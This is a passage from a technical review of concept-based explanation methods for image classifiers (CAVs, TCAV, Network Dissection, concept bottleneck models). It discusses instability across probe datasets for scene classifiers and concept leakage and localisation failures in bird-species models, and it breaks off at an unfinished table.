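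These problems also appeared in photographs of skin lesions. Nicolson and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to recognise melanoma and built CAVs for medical concepts, using random pictures as negative examples. The linear classifiers were only 50% to 65% accurate, close to chance. Accuracy rose to 60% to 75% with negatives that experts had labelled as lacking the concept, but the CAV for "regular vascular structures" was then most similar to the one for "irregular vascular structures". They concluded that neither set of CAVs gave meaningful TCAV scores. Yet many scores agreed across layers, and irregular features appeared to count towards melanoma, as a doctor would expect, so scores can evidently be consistent and plausible even when the CAVs do not represent their concepts.

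### From drawn shapes to photographs

The Elements results show that neither good classification nor accurate concept classifiers on the probe dataset guarantees that a post-hoc CBM's concepts are valid. This conclusion holds however realistic the pictures are, but how often such failures occur depends on that realism.

Some of the tests also work on photographs. The discriminator needs no concept labels for the task's images, so a researcher can run it before applying Broden concepts to bird photographs. CUB links each species to a list of attributes, which can serve as an approximate version of the true rule. A researcher can train a class layer on people's labels, as Koh and colleagues did in independent training, and then give it the scores of a post-hoc CBM. A large drop in accuracy compared with the usual trained layer would be a warning, although wrong labels or badly scaled scores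 could also cause one.

The main comparisons with known concepts also concern validity, and a valid score may still have no effect on the class. On Elements, a researcher could measure the effect directly by changing only an object's texture and recording the change in the class score. Such an isolated change is much harder to make in a photograph of a woodpecker.

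## Scene photographs: how the explanation changes with the probe dataset

Nobody knows the rule by which a network recognises a bedroom, so researchers can't check a scene classifier's explanation against a known answer, as they can on Elements. They can still run a weaker test by checking whether the same network gets the same explanation from different photographs, as it should. Ramaswamy and colleagues explained one ResNet-18 trained on Places365 twice, once with ADE20k as the probe dataset and once with Pascal.

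They split each dataset at random, using 60% of the photographs to build explanations, 20% to choose settings and 20% to report results. They applied three methods to both datasets: regression from human concept labels to the network's predictions, Network Dissection's labels for single channels (which they call neurons), and CAVs on the pooled features.

### Regressions that share one concept or none

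For ten randomly chosen scenes, Ramaswamy and colleagues list up to five concepts with the largest coefficients for each of the two probe datasets. The two lists share exactly one concept for eight of the scenes and none for the other two, the hockey arena and the legislative chamber.

| Predicted scene | Explanation from ADE20k | Explanation from Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| Hockey arena | grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | plaything, road |
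| Legislative chamber | seat, chair, pedestal, flag, witness stand | microphone, book, paper |
| Corn field | field, plant, sky, streetlight | tire, sky, dog, water, signboard |
| Bedroom | bed, cup, tapestry, lamp, blind | bed, frame, wood, sofa, bedclothes |

A reader of the ADE20k explanation would conclude that the network recognises hockey arenas by the ice and the stands. The Pascal explanation suggests toys and roads. It is hard to believe that the network relies on these, but the explanation may correctly describe correlations in Pascal. Some of the disagreement is only in wording, such as "shelf" in one list for hardware stores and "shelves" in the other.

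### Half of the channel labels change

Network Dissection found a label for 123 of the 512 channels on both ADE20k and Pascal. Ramaswamy and colleagues report in the conference version that 60 of the 123 received very different labels. Their supplement gives 69 (56%) and lists every one, so 69 is the better figure. Channel 239 is labelled "pool table" on ADE20k (IoU 0.069) and "horse" on Pascal (IoU 0.171). Channel 257 changes from "tent" to "bus".

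To test whether a channel might respond to both concepts, Ramaswamy and colleagues checked how well each channel's label from one dataset fit that channel on the other. The second concept also passed the 0.04 threshold in only 7 of the 69 cases, and they concluded that channels with several meanings do not explain the differences.

Differences between the datasets' label vocabularies weaken this check. For 22 of the 69 channels, the Pascal label is "bus", "tvmonitor", "airplane" or "pottedplant", and the label's IoU on ADE20k is 0.0 for all 22. ADE20k uses labels such as "autobus", "plane" and "plant" instead, so the scores are probably zero because the Pascal labels don't exist there. Channel 172, which is labeled "car" on ADE20k and "bus" on Pascal, may respond to vehicles in general.

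The IoU also depends on how common a concept is in the dataset. Network Dissection marks the strongest 0.5% of a channel's activations. If horses covered only 0.02% of the area of a dataset's photographs, a channel that marked every horse would have an IoU of at most 0.02/0.5, or 0.04. The same channel could have a much higher IoU on photographs with more horses. Channel 239 has an IoU with "horse" of 0.011 on ADE20k, and a difference in the number of horses could account for much of the gap to 0.171.

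### Concept vectors at nearly right angles

For the CAVs, Ramaswamy and colleagues chose 32 concepts that appear in more than 1% of the photographs. They measured how well each vector recognises its concept by its AUC, the probability that a random photograph with the concept scores higher than a random one without it. The vectors recognise their concepts well, with a mean AUC of 92.0% on ADE20k and 88.1% on Pascal. But the ADE20k and Pascal vectors for the same concept point in very different directions, with cosines ranging from −0.024 for "rock" to 0.267 for "ceiling".

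The paper gives the average cosine as 0.078 in the text and 0.087 in a figure. The 32 values in the supplement have a mean of 0.087 and a median of 0.078, so the text evidently reports the median. A cosine of 0.087 corresponds to an angle of 85 degrees. The vectors are still weakly related, since 29 of the 32 cosines are positive and only about 16 would be if the directions were random.

As on Elements, nearly perpendicular directions can give the same scores, so the ADE20k vector for "sofa" might still find sofas in Pascal despite the low cosines. Scoring each dataset with the other's vectors would test this, but the published AUCs appear to be measured only on each vector's own dataset. The angle still matters for TCAV, because w_k · v can easily have opposite signs for two vectors 85 degrees apart.

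Some of the angle could be noise. A concept present in 1% of the photographs has only about 60 positive examples in Pascal's training split, which is few for estimating a direction in 512 dimensions. In *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) study the noise from sampling negative examples. They prove that, under mild conditions and with the positive examples fixed, the variance of a logistic-regression CAV falls roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of negatives, so using four times as many negatives roughly halves the typical error from sampling them. Their experiments, which include a ResNet-50, support this result.

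However, as negatives are added, the vector converges to a limit that depends on both the positive pictures and the dataset that supplies the negatives. Adding negatives from ADE20k therefore brings the ADE20k vector closer to ADE20k's limit, not to Pascal's. Comparing CAVs built from two separate halves of ADE20k would show how much of the 85-degree angle is noise, but Ramaswamy and colleagues do not report this control.

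### A second team finds the same instability

Piratla, Heo and colleagues (2023), in *Estimation of Concept Explanations Should be Uncertainty-Aware*, repeated the comparison on a Places365 ResNet-18. They used 50 scenes with at least 20 examples in each dataset and about 730 concepts, after removing concepts that were themselves scenes. For each method, they ranked the concepts by importance, scaled the ranks from 0 to 1, and averaged how far each concept's rank moved between ADE20k and Pascal, counting only concepts with non-zero importance.

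The average shift was 0.41 for both regression on human labels and TCAV. In two unrelated rankings, a concept's rank would differ by 0.33 on average, and by about 0.5 if it ranked at the top of one of them, so a shift of 0.41 is close to no agreement. The average shift was smaller, at 0.32 and 0.33, for two methods that take their concept scores from CLIP. CLIP applies the same vocabulary to both datasets, so part of this reduction may come from removing differences in labelling, although these methods also differ from the regression in other ways.

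Piratla and colleagues' own method, U-ACE, had a shift of 0.19. It also uses CLIP, but estimates an error range for each concept score and reduces the importance of uncertain concepts. In a simplified case, the importance of a concept is approximately

(u · w) / (u · u + λσ²),

where u is the concept's average direction, w is the direction that determines the output, σ² is the variance of the concept's direction and λ sets the strength of the correction. If u · w and u · u are both 1 and λ is 1, a concept with no uncertainty gets an importance of 1, and one with a variance of 4 gets 0.2.

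A smaller shift is an improvement only if the explanation is also correct, since a method that always returned the same list would have a shift of zero. Piratla and colleagues check quality by comparing U-ACE with the regression on human labels, which they consider closest to the truth. But that regression shifts by 0.41 when the probe dataset changes, so closeness to it is weak evidence that an explanation describes the network correctly.

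### What differs between two sets of photographs

Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the instability comes from differences in what the datasets contain. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal's photographs and 0.5% of ADE20k's, or roughly 1,200 photographs against 100. Chairs appear at more similar rates, 13.5% and 16.7%. In a collection of photographs, unlike in Elements, how often each concept appears depends on what people chose to photograph.

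Rare concepts are harder to measure. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a bound on the error of an AUC. With probability 1 − δ, the measured value is within

√( log(2/δ) / (2ρ(1 − ρ)n) )

of the true one, where n is the number of pictures and ρ is the share that show the concept. For "dog" and 95% confidence, this gives 0.31 on ADE20k's test split, which contains about 20 photographs of dogs, and 0.09 on Pascal's. The bound is a worst case, and the real errors are probably much smaller, but it shows how unequal the evidence is.

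Yan and colleagues also propose testing stability by resampling the probe dataset 100 times, with replacement, and counting how often a channel keeps its label. On a ResNet-50, Network Dissection's labels were more stable than CLIP-Dissect's. This test can reveal noise, but not the effect of changing datasets, because every sample comes from the same collection. A channel could be labelled "pool table" in all 100 samples of ADE20k and still be labelled "horse" on Pascal.

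If a concept is missing from the probe dataset, the dataset contains no evidence about it. Piratla and colleagues trained a small network to separate red and green pictures from blue and white ones. All four colours were equally common, so red and green should have mattered equally. When they removed red from the probe dataset, most methods gave red the wrong importance, and a user would have concluded that green mattered more. U-ACE reported a wide error range instead.

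Concepts also appear in different contexts in the two datasets. Pascal's bedroom photographs tend to show a person or an animal on a bed and little else of the room, while ADE20k's show the whole room. Only Pascal's tree farm photographs include people. "Bed" therefore occurs with fur and faces in Pascal and with lamps and curtains in ADE20k, and its CAV can pick up either.

When concepts occur together, an explanation can also include the wrong one. Suppose a network predicts "corn field" for every photograph of an open field and for no others. A probe dataset of 1,000 photographs has no label for fields, but 100 of the photographs show one. Dogs appear in 40 of these and in 60 of the other 900. The odds of the prediction are 40 to 60 with a dog and 60 to 840 without one, so a logistic regression on "dog" gives it a coefficient of ln(0.667/0.071), or 2.2, even though the network ignores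 dogs. If the dataset had a "field" label, the regression could predict the output perfectly from that label, and "dog" would add nothing. Pascal may lack such a label, since three of the 69 channels are "field" detectors on ADE20k and all three have an IoU of 0.0 with "field" on Pascal.

ADE20k and Pascal differ in all these ways at once, so comparing them can't show which difference matters. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of co-occurrence. They trained a VGG-16 on photographs of skin lesions, then pasted a microscope lens into some of the pictures in the probe dataset. The network had never seen this lens in training, so it could not have learned to rely on it. As the correlation between the lens and melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94 across nine versions of the probe dataset, the share of total importance that a linear probe assigned to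 the lens also rose, up to 12%. The network's features encode melanoma, and a probe can use them to predict anything that accompanies melanoma.

CAVs did no better, as their scores for the lens stayed high and fluctuated. In a related test with a timestamp that no training picture contained, the correct score was zero, but the ordinary CAV's score swung between 0.5% and 11% from one version to the next. The pattern-based CAV's score was steadier but stayed at about 9%. Pahde and colleagues' proof doesn't cover signals correlated with the concept.

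Rane and colleagues' alternative, ICON, analyses all concepts and the class together. It divides the variation in a layer's features among them, assigns variation shared by several concepts to the strongest one, and reports how much remains unexplained. In the last two layers, it assigned less than 1% to the lens in all nine versions. However, the rule for shared variation is a convention, and it will be wrong if the network uses the weaker concept. The tests also used skin photographs, so they are not direct evidence about a ResNet-18 with hundreds of scene concepts.

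### Concepts that are harder to learn than the class

Ramaswamy and colleagues raise another doubt, which would remain even if the explanations were stable. Explaining "bedroom" by "bed" seems to assume that the network first learns to recognise beds and then uses them to recognise bedrooms. That order is doubtful if beds are harder to recognise than bedrooms.

To compare the two, they used logistic regressions on features from the ImageNet ResNet-18, one for every concept with more than 10 positive examples. For the scenes, they used the accuracy of the Places365 classifier itself. The measure is average precision, which summarises what share of the pictures a classifier flags are correct, across all possible cut-offs. Because precision is naturally higher for common concepts, they adjusted it as if every concept and class were equally rare, at 1 in 365 for scenes and 1 in 200 for birds.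 For a scene concept at a single cut-off, the adjusted precision is

t / (t + 364f),

where t is the share of pictures with the concept that the classifier finds and f is the share of other pictures that it flags by mistake.

| Dataset | Median for concepts | Median for classes |
|---|---|---|
| Broden concepts, Places365 scenes | 7.6% | 37.5% |
| CUB attributes, CUB species | 2.3% | 65.9% |

These low values are compatible with the high AUCs of the CAVs. A classifier that finds 80% of toilets and wrongly flags 1% of other pictures has an adjusted precision of only 0.8/(0.8 + 3.64), or 18%. The adjustment is especially severe for common bird attributes. If 40% of birds have a black wing, and a classifier finds 80% of them while flagging 20% of the rest, its precision on real photographs is 73%, but its adjusted precision is 2%. The CUB result therefore doesn't mean that the attributes are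 almost unrecognisable.

Ramaswamy and colleagues' clearest example is "bathroom", a class with an adjusted average precision of 43.3%. Zhou and colleagues' decomposition explains it with five concepts that have lower adjusted average precision, and so are harder to learn: toilet (39.9%), shower (18.8%), countertop (12.6%), bathtub (11.1%) and screen door (9.6%). Across ten scenes with five concepts each, 36 of the 50 concepts are harder to learn than the scene they explain. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that concepts must be easy to learn for an explanation to be correct, but that this alone is not enough.

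That conclusion is too strong, because a network can predict a class by combining several weak signals. Suppose it has five weak detectors, one for each of the bathroom's concepts. Each responds to 60% of bathroom photographs and 5% of others, and their mistakes are independent. Predicting "bathroom" from any one of them gives an adjusted precision of 3%. If the network instead uses all five and predicts "bathroom" when at least three respond, it finds 68% of bathroom photographs and wrongly flags 0.12% of others, which raises the adjusted precision to 62%. A probe for "toilet" could also use the other four signals, but they would only help it find bathrooms, and many photographs of bathrooms show no toilet.

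The comparison also favours the scene classes over the concepts. Places365 has about 5,000 training photographs per scene, while some concepts had just over 10 positive examples. With so few, the probe may fail to find a concept that the features contain. All the scene classifier's layers were trained on the scene classes, whereas the concept probes used frozen features. Ramaswamy and colleagues report that using features from a Places365 network made no significant difference. This answers the objection that ImageNet features are the wrong ones, but the Places365 network was not trained to recognise concepts such as toilets either.

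Finally, the experiment tests only the pooled features. A toilet may fill only one of the 49 positions in the last grid, and pooling dilutes its signal by averaging it with the other 48. An earlier layer could also detect the toilet clearly but pass on only evidence for a bathroom. In either case, a toilet probe on the pooled features could perform poorly even though the toilet had influenced the prediction.

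The result is better evidence against the narrower claim that the last layer has a reliable toilet score and uses it to choose "bathroom". An unreliable score is a serious problem for post-hoc CBMs, which compute their concept scores from these same features. If the best linear score for "screen door" is poor, a bottleneck that includes that concept will have an invalid score for it, whatever the original network does.

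### Choosing photographs and concepts

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using a probe dataset that resembles the network's training data, and using only concepts that are easier to learn than the class they explain. Based on their study with people, they also recommend keeping explanations short. They admit that few probe datasets are available and call for new ones with more varied and better labels.

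They also suggest a way to measure how suitable a probe dataset is. They erased the network's last layer and trained a new one on the probe photographs to imitate the original predictions. The retrained network agreed with the original on 75.7% of ADE20k's photographs and 63.7% of Pascal's. They call these figures strict upper bounds on how much of the network a concept explanation can capture. The bounds are not strict, because the original last layer has the same form as the new one and would agree 100% of the time. The figures are still a useful warning of how much of that layer the probe photographs leave undetermined, and computing them requires no concept labels.

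A probe dataset that more closely matches the training data should make explanations more stable, but it won't separate concepts that also occur together in the training data, such as beds and pillows.

Filtering by learnability can also remove the wrong concepts. The decomposition explains "art gallery" by binder, drawing, painting, frame and sculpture. Only "binder", at 42.6%, is easier to learn than the class itself, at 27.4%. The rule would therefore remove the other four concepts, including painting and sculpture, and explain "art gallery" by "binder" alone.

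Even with both recommendations, the explanation is still based on correlations. Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore also propose using generative models to produce versions of a photograph with and without a concept, then recording how the network's prediction changes.

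## Bird photographs: what the concept scores contain and which part of the bird they follow

CUB allows checks that scene photographs do not, because each of its photographs comes with attribute labels and part positions from crowd workers. Researchers can use the labels to test whether a score for "red wing" is right, and the positions to test whether it depends on the wing. Several groups have run such tests on ResNet-18 bottlenecks. However, most CBMs for birds learn from labels that don't describe individual photographs.

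### One list of concepts for a whole species

Koh and colleagues used a majority vote for their 112-concept version, which marks a concept as present in every photograph of a species if workers marked it in most of them. Suppose 60% of the photographs of a species show males with black throats and 40% show females with white throats. Every photograph then gets the label "black throat", including those of females and any in which the throat is out of view.

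Saralajew and colleagues compared these species labels with the workers' original labels for the same 112 concepts. The two sets agree on about 82% of image-concept pairs. Workers also recorded how certain they were. Keeping only the most certain labels, which cover about 55% of the pairs, raises the agreement to just 84%. In roughly 65% of the disagreements, the worker saw a concept that the species label marks as absent. Conflicts therefore seem to come more often from concepts that only a minority of a species' photographs show than from typical concepts that are hidden from view.

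An agreement of 82% is not high, because marking every concept as absent would match at least 75% of the species labels. According to *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026), the 112 concepts form 28 mutually exclusive groups, such as wing colour, so at most 28 concepts can be present at once.

Labelling concepts by species also lets a model get every concept right by recognising the species and giving its list of concepts, without using any evidence from the wing or the beak. Saralajew and colleagues argue that a model following the visible evidence would match the species labels only about 82% of the time, so any higher accuracy must come from cues to the species. Their ResNet-18 CBM and CEM both reach about 95% concept accuracy.

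This argument depends on the workers' labels being right. Suppose the species labels are right for 95% of the pairs and the workers make independent mistakes on 14%. The two sets of labels would still agree on 0.95 × 0.86 + 0.05 × 0.14, or 82%, and a model that labelled every bird correctly would match 95% of the species labels. The small effect of certainty counts against careless labelling as the main cause, though workers can also be wrong when they are certain.

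Saralajew and colleagues then trained classifiers to predict the species from the workers' labels alone. The best, a small neural network, reached 37.5% accuracy, and simpler classifiers did slightly worse. Many CBMs exceed 70% on the same birds, so the labelled concepts don't account for all of their accuracy.

The 37.5% is a reference point that a network could legitimately exceed. If two species differ only in leg colour and workers get it wrong in 20% of the photographs, the workers' labels can separate the species at most 80% of the time, while a network that detected the leg colour correctly would always succeed. A yes-or-no label also records only whether, for example, the bill is shorter than the head, while a network could register how much shorter. The standard training split has 4,796 photographs, about 24 per species, so the classifiers also had few examples from which to learn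 how mistakes and plumages vary.

### Can the concept scores account for the prediction?

In their audit, Saralajew and colleagues trained a joint CBM and a CEM, both with a ResNet-18 backbone, under each kind of label. They then froze the models and fitted logistic regressions that predict the species from the models' concept outputs. These regressions are also called probes, but they recover classes from concept scores, whereas the probes in earlier sections recover concepts from features. The audit uses three differences in accuracy:

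- The bypass gap is the model's own species accuracy minus the accuracy of a probe on its concept scores. A large gap suggests that the prediction uses information missing from the scores.
- The encoding gap is the accuracy of the probe on the scores minus that of a probe on the same scores rounded to yes or no.
- The embedding gap, which applies only to the CEM, is the accuracy of a probe on its concept vectors minus that of the probe on its scores.

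| Labels | Model | Model's own accuracy | Probe on scores | Probe on rounded scores | Probe on vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per image | CEM | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% | 68.6% |
| Per image | CBM | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% | – |
| Per species | CEM | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% | 75.0% |
| Per species | CBM | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% | – |

With per-image labels, the CEM has a bypass gap of 15.3 points. The probe on its vectors closes this gap completely, so the information missing from the scores is in the vectors. A user who sees only the scores therefore can't reconstruct why the CEM chose a species.

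The CBM's gaps are 1.0 and 3.6 points. A standard CBM predicts the class only from its concept scores, so these gaps probably come from fitting a new probe after training instead of using the class layer trained with the backbone. Saralajew and colleagues accept that this could explain part of the difference. A few points of the CEM's gap could have the same cause, which matters little for the 15.3-point gap but more for the 7.2-point gap under species labels.

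The CBM's scores can be invalid even when the bypass gap is small. With per-image labels, a probe on these scores identifies the species of 57.2% of the birds, compared with 37.5% for classifiers using the workers' labels. The probe still identifies 52.1% when the scores are rounded to yes or no. The scores are much less successful at predicting the labelled concepts, which is their intended purpose, with an AUC of 64%, where 50% is chance.

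A harmless explanation for this is that random labelling mistakes partly cancel in training, so the CBM's predictions may be more consistent than any single worker's labels, while mistakes in the test labels lower its measured AUC. The CBM may also recognise the species first and then predict the concepts typical of that species. A further result is consistent with both explanations, since CBMs trained on per-image labels match the species labels 84% of the time but the per-image labels only 80% of the time.

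The evidence for the second account is stronger when the models learn from species labels. Saralajew and colleagues rounded the CEM's 112 scores for each test bird and looked for the species whose list was most similar. This identified the right species for 70.5% of the birds without a trained class layer. The rounded scores differed from the nearest list in 3.9 concepts on average, whereas the workers' labels differ from the list of the bird's own species in about 20. The comparison somewhat favours the CEM, because the nearest list may belong to another species and some of the 20 are workers' mistakes. Even so, the CEM evidently assigns birds nearly complete species profiles, probably including many concepts that the photograph doesn't show.

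### Smaller patches, less information about the species

A ResNet-18 can assign such profiles because each position in its last grid depends on most or all of the image. To test how much this matters, Saralajew and colleagues compared a ResNet-50 with three BagNets, networks in which every feature depends only on a small square of pixels. The squares were 33, 17 and 9 pixels wide. None of these models uses a ResNet-18, and all learned from species labels.

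Each model computes the cosine similarity between a concept's vector and the features at every position, and takes the highest value as the concept score. In the basic version, every concept has its own set of features, and training uses only the concept labels. A linear probe then predicts the species from the frozen scores.

| Backbone | Change from the basic version | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy of the probe |
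|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | None | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| BagNet-33 | None | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| BagNet-17 | None | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| BagNet-9 | None | 76.2% | 15.9% |
| ResNet-50 | Concepts share features | 82.5% | 64.7% |
| BagNet-33 | Concepts share features | 77.2% | 20.6% |
| BagNet-33 | Joint training with species | 70.6% | 55.0% |

Replacing the ResNet-50 with a BagNet-33 lowers species accuracy by about 29 points but concept accuracy by only 5. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that most of the class information in the ResNet-50's scores comes from outside a local patch. But some of the loss may have other causes. A BagNet differs from a ResNet-50 in more than its field of view, as they acknowledge, and small patches also remove legitimate evidence, since a 9-pixel square can't contain a striped wing or a whole bill. The BagNet-9's concept accuracy of 76.2% is about what a model would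 get by marking every concept as absent, so its low species accuracy is weak evidence about leakage.

Joint training has the opposite effect, raising the BagNet-33's species accuracy by 12 points and lowering its concept accuracy by 20, to below that of a model that marks every concept absent. The class loss therefore makes the scores more useful for identifying the species but less reliable as evidence for the concepts, even when each feature covers only a small patch of the image.

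The BagNet-33 reaches 42.8% when trained on species labels, but only 25.2% when trained on the workers' per-image labels, which themselves support 37.5%. Saralajew and colleagues treat the 42.8% and the 37.5% as comparable, although the two figures are based on different kinds of labels. Their similarity also doesn't show that the information is about the named concepts, since different information can support the same accuracy.

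Their fourth explanation, after field of view, shared features and joint training, concerns the length of the feature vector. In a standard CBM, a concept score is

s = ‖w‖ ‖z‖ cos θ,

where w is the concept's weight vector, z is the feature vector and θ is the angle between them. A longer z makes every positive score larger, and the number of concepts with extreme scores rises with its length (a correlation of 0.575). When Saralajew and colleagues scaled both vectors to length 1, concept accuracy stayed at about 82%, but species accuracy fell from 39.8% to 3.4%. They take this as evidence that length carries class information. However, all the models in the table above use scores without length, and probes recover up to 72% from them. The collapse may instead reflect the difficulty of training a class layer on scores confined to a narrow range.

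### Five years of tests for the right body part

Soon after the first CBM, researchers began to doubt that the scores follow the right part of the bird. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, drew saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect a score. The maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and none of the saliency methods highlighted the leg for "leg color". Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation*, found that a model could predict bill length without using the bill, and that concepts with similar scores often had similar maps.

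In *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Huang, Song and colleagues (2024) extended this idea from individual examples to a benchmark with eight backbones, including ResNet-18. They cropped each photograph to the bird, found the peak of the concept's saliency map and drew a box 90 pixels wide around it. The concept passes if the box contains the annotated part.

| ResNet-18 model | Concepts in the right place | Species accuracy |
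|---|---|---|
| No bottleneck | – | 78.8% |
| Standard CBM | 22.6% | 77.2% |
| Label-free CBM | 29.5% | 77.8% |
| PCBM | 34.1% | 77.3% |
| Huang and colleagues' model | 62.8% | 78.6% |

The box covers 16% of a standard 224-pixel image, so a randomly placed box would pass about 16% of the time. The standard CBM does not pass much more often than that.

Huang and colleagues blame average pooling, which mixes features from all parts of the bird before the network predicts the concepts. Their model instead compares 2,000 learned patterns with every position in the grid and predicts concepts from the best matches. This change alone raises the result on ResNet-18 to 44.6%. Further training objectives provide the rest of the improvement. One of them makes concept maps more similar when the concepts belong to the same part and less similar when they belong to different parts.

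The comparison with older models isn't quite even. Their maps come from Grad-CAM++, a separate method that estimates which regions matter, while the new model produces its own maps, which are trained partly for this purpose. Better maps could therefore raise the result without a matching change in what the concept scores depend on. Huang and colleagues address this by blanking out the relevant part of the bird. Concept accuracy then falls much more in their full model than in their basic version, which is better evidence that the full model uses that part.

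Covering parts of the image tests dependence more directly than a map does. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) found that masking the belly changed predictions about the belly no more than predictions about the back or forehead. Saralajew and colleagues report that masking in these experiments changed the concept accuracy of a CEM and a probabilistic CBM by at most 3.5 points, whether the mask covered the relevant region or another one. They also cite a 2025 study by Jeon and colleagues, in which the scores of label-free CBMs kept 87% to 90% of their value after the concept's region was removed.

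Such failures aren't inevitable. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, trained CBMs with a VGG-11 backbone on pictures of three playing cards, where each concept is one card. When the cards appeared in many combinations, the maps for most concepts placed 70% to 80% of the positive evidence on the right card. When each class always had the same three cards, most maps were wrong, although concept accuracy was 99.99%. In this version, the two and four of hearts always appeared together, so the network could predict both labels without telling the cards apart. The four of clubs appeared in two combinations, and its map was right.

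CUB's species labels resemble the version with fixed combinations. If every photograph of a species has the same list of concepts, a model can predict a wing concept as well from the bird's head as from its wing.

### The head as a stand-in for the wing

The BagNet-33 allows a more exact test of this explanation, because each of its scores comes from a single patch whose position is known. Saralajew and colleagues trained it with each kind of label and measured how often the highest-scoring patch was within about 34 pixels of the right part, in images 224 pixels wide. They counted only concepts that were present and that the model predicted correctly.

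| Part | Species labels | Per-image labels |
|---|---|---|
| Head and bill | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

A circle with a radius of 34 pixels covers about 7% of the image, which is roughly how often a random patch would find a given part. With species labels, the model finds tails and legs less often than that. The head is the most useful part for telling species apart, and the model uses it for concepts all over the bird.

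Per-image labels more than double the figure for the body, and since the architecture is the same, the labels must be responsible. But a stricter test shows a much smaller improvement. For pairs of concepts that share a description, such as a brown wing and a brown breast, it checks whether each concept's patch is closer to its own part than to the other concept's part. The model trained on species labels gets 51.9% right and the one trained on per-image labels 56.9%, where chance is 50%. Per-image labels evidently move many scores away from the head without reliably moving them to the right part.

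A ResNet-18's scores have no single patch of this kind, so Saralajew and colleagues tested the CEM by blurring the bird part named in a concept and, for comparison, random regions and unrelated parts. Both models in this test learned from species labels.

| Blurred region | Fall in BagNet-33 score (scale −1 to 1) | Fall in CEM score (scale 0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| The named part | 0.437 | 0.034 |
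| An unrelated part | 0.284 | 0.031 |
| A random region | 0.082 | 0.017 |

The CEM's scores hardly change when the named part is blurred, and they change almost as much when an unrelated part is blurred. Yet blurring the named part changes the predicted species for 19.4% of the pairs. This is consistent with the bypass gap, because the vectors can change with the image even if the score doesn't. The evidence would be stronger if the results included how often random blurring changes the species.

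The absolute size of the CEM's drop is also hard to interpret because its scores are probabilities. If blurring reduces the odds for "red wing" from 148:1 to 20:1, the network has lost a good deal of evidence, but the probability falls only from 0.993 to 0.952. Comparing the odds would show whether this happened, but it would not help much if the odds fell equally for unrelated parts, and the nearly equal probabilities suggest that they did.

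The BagNet-33's scores are far more sensitive, but often to the wrong part. Blurring an unrelated part has about two-thirds of the effect of blurring the named one. Blurring the named part lowers the score by 0.755 for head concepts, but by only 0.135 for concepts elsewhere on the bird.

### PCBM on a frozen bird classifier

The models in the audit learned their features together with the concepts, whereas PCBM leaves an existing classifier's features unchanged. Aysel and colleagues examined PCBM in January 2025, using the same downloaded ResNet-18 for birds as Yuksekgonul and colleagues. They reached 59.1% accuracy, close to the published 58.8%, but needed 100 pictures with each concept and 100 without it. With 50 of each, the number used in the original experiments, none of their settings exceeded 34.1%.

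They also measured 75.4% for the ResNet-18 without a bottleneck, compared with the 61.2% that Yuksekgonul and colleagues reported. PCBM would then lower accuracy by 16 points instead of 2.4. Huang and colleagues, who cropped the images to the bird, found a drop of only 1.5 points, so the size of the drop depends heavily on how researchers prepare the photographs and train the models.

To see where a concept score comes from, Aysel and colleagues introduced concept activation mapping. The map weights each of the 512 channels in the last grid by the corresponding entry of the CAV:

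F_j = (1/512) Σ_k c_jk E_k.

E_k is the 7 × 7 map of channel k, and c_jk is the entry for that channel in the vector of concept j. The average of F_j over the 49 positions is c_j · z / 512, which is the concept score up to a constant factor. F_j therefore divides the score exactly among grid positions, but not exactly among parts of the bird, because each position depends on a large area of the image.

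The concept global importance metric, one of three metrics proposed by Aysel and colleagues, compares the model's use of a concept with human labels across all 200 species. The first version is the cosine similarity between the concept's 200 class weights and 200 values from 0 to 1 for the degree to which each species has the concept. The second version replaces the weights with the concept's average score for each species, and the third uses the product of the weight and the average score.

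The expected values were near 1, but the results vary widely and many are negative. The three versions give −0.63, 0.82 and −0.33 for "black eye colour"; 0.61, 0.39 and 0.60 for "solid wing pattern"; and −0.36, 0.16 and 0.23 for "grey upper-part colour".

Low values in the first version are weak evidence of a bad explanation. Suppose two of three species have black eyes, so the human list is (1, 1, 0), and the model's weights for that concept are (−1, −1, −2). The cosine is −0.58. Adding 2 to every weight gives (1, 1, 0) and raises the cosine to 1, but the predictions don't change, because every species' score rises by the same amount. The sparsity penalty favors some of these equivalent sets of weights over others, but the cosine still doesn't measure whether the model uses black eyes correctly. A good classifier also doesn't need to give a large weight to every concept a species has, since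 one distinctive feature may be enough.

The concept existence metric avoids this problem because it is computed on single photographs. It is the share of the concepts contributing most to the prediction, measured by weight times score, that the labels mark as present.

| Concepts ranked by | Top concept, all test images | Top five, all test images | Top concept, correct predictions | Top five, correct predictions |
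|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 39.2% | 37.1% | 48.5% | 44.8% |
| Score | 84.3% | 77.2% | 85.4% | 80.7% |
| Weight times score | 49.3% | 41.2% | 55.4% | 45.8% |

The concepts with the highest scores are usually present in the photograph, but those ranked highest in the explanation often are not. For an American redstart with a black throat, the most important concept was "white throat". Even for correctly classified birds, the top concept is absent in about 45% of the photographs. Not every such case is an error, because a concept's absence can count in favour of a species when both its weight and its score are negative. Even then, listing only "white throat" would mislead readers, because it doesn't show that the absence of a white throat counted in the species' favour.

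The concept location metric uses the activation maps to mark the most active region of the image, then checks whether the centre of the relevant body part lies inside it. It covers the 89 concepts that belong to a body part.

| Share of the image marked | Top concept in the right place | Top five in the right place | Expected for a random region |
|---|---|---|---|
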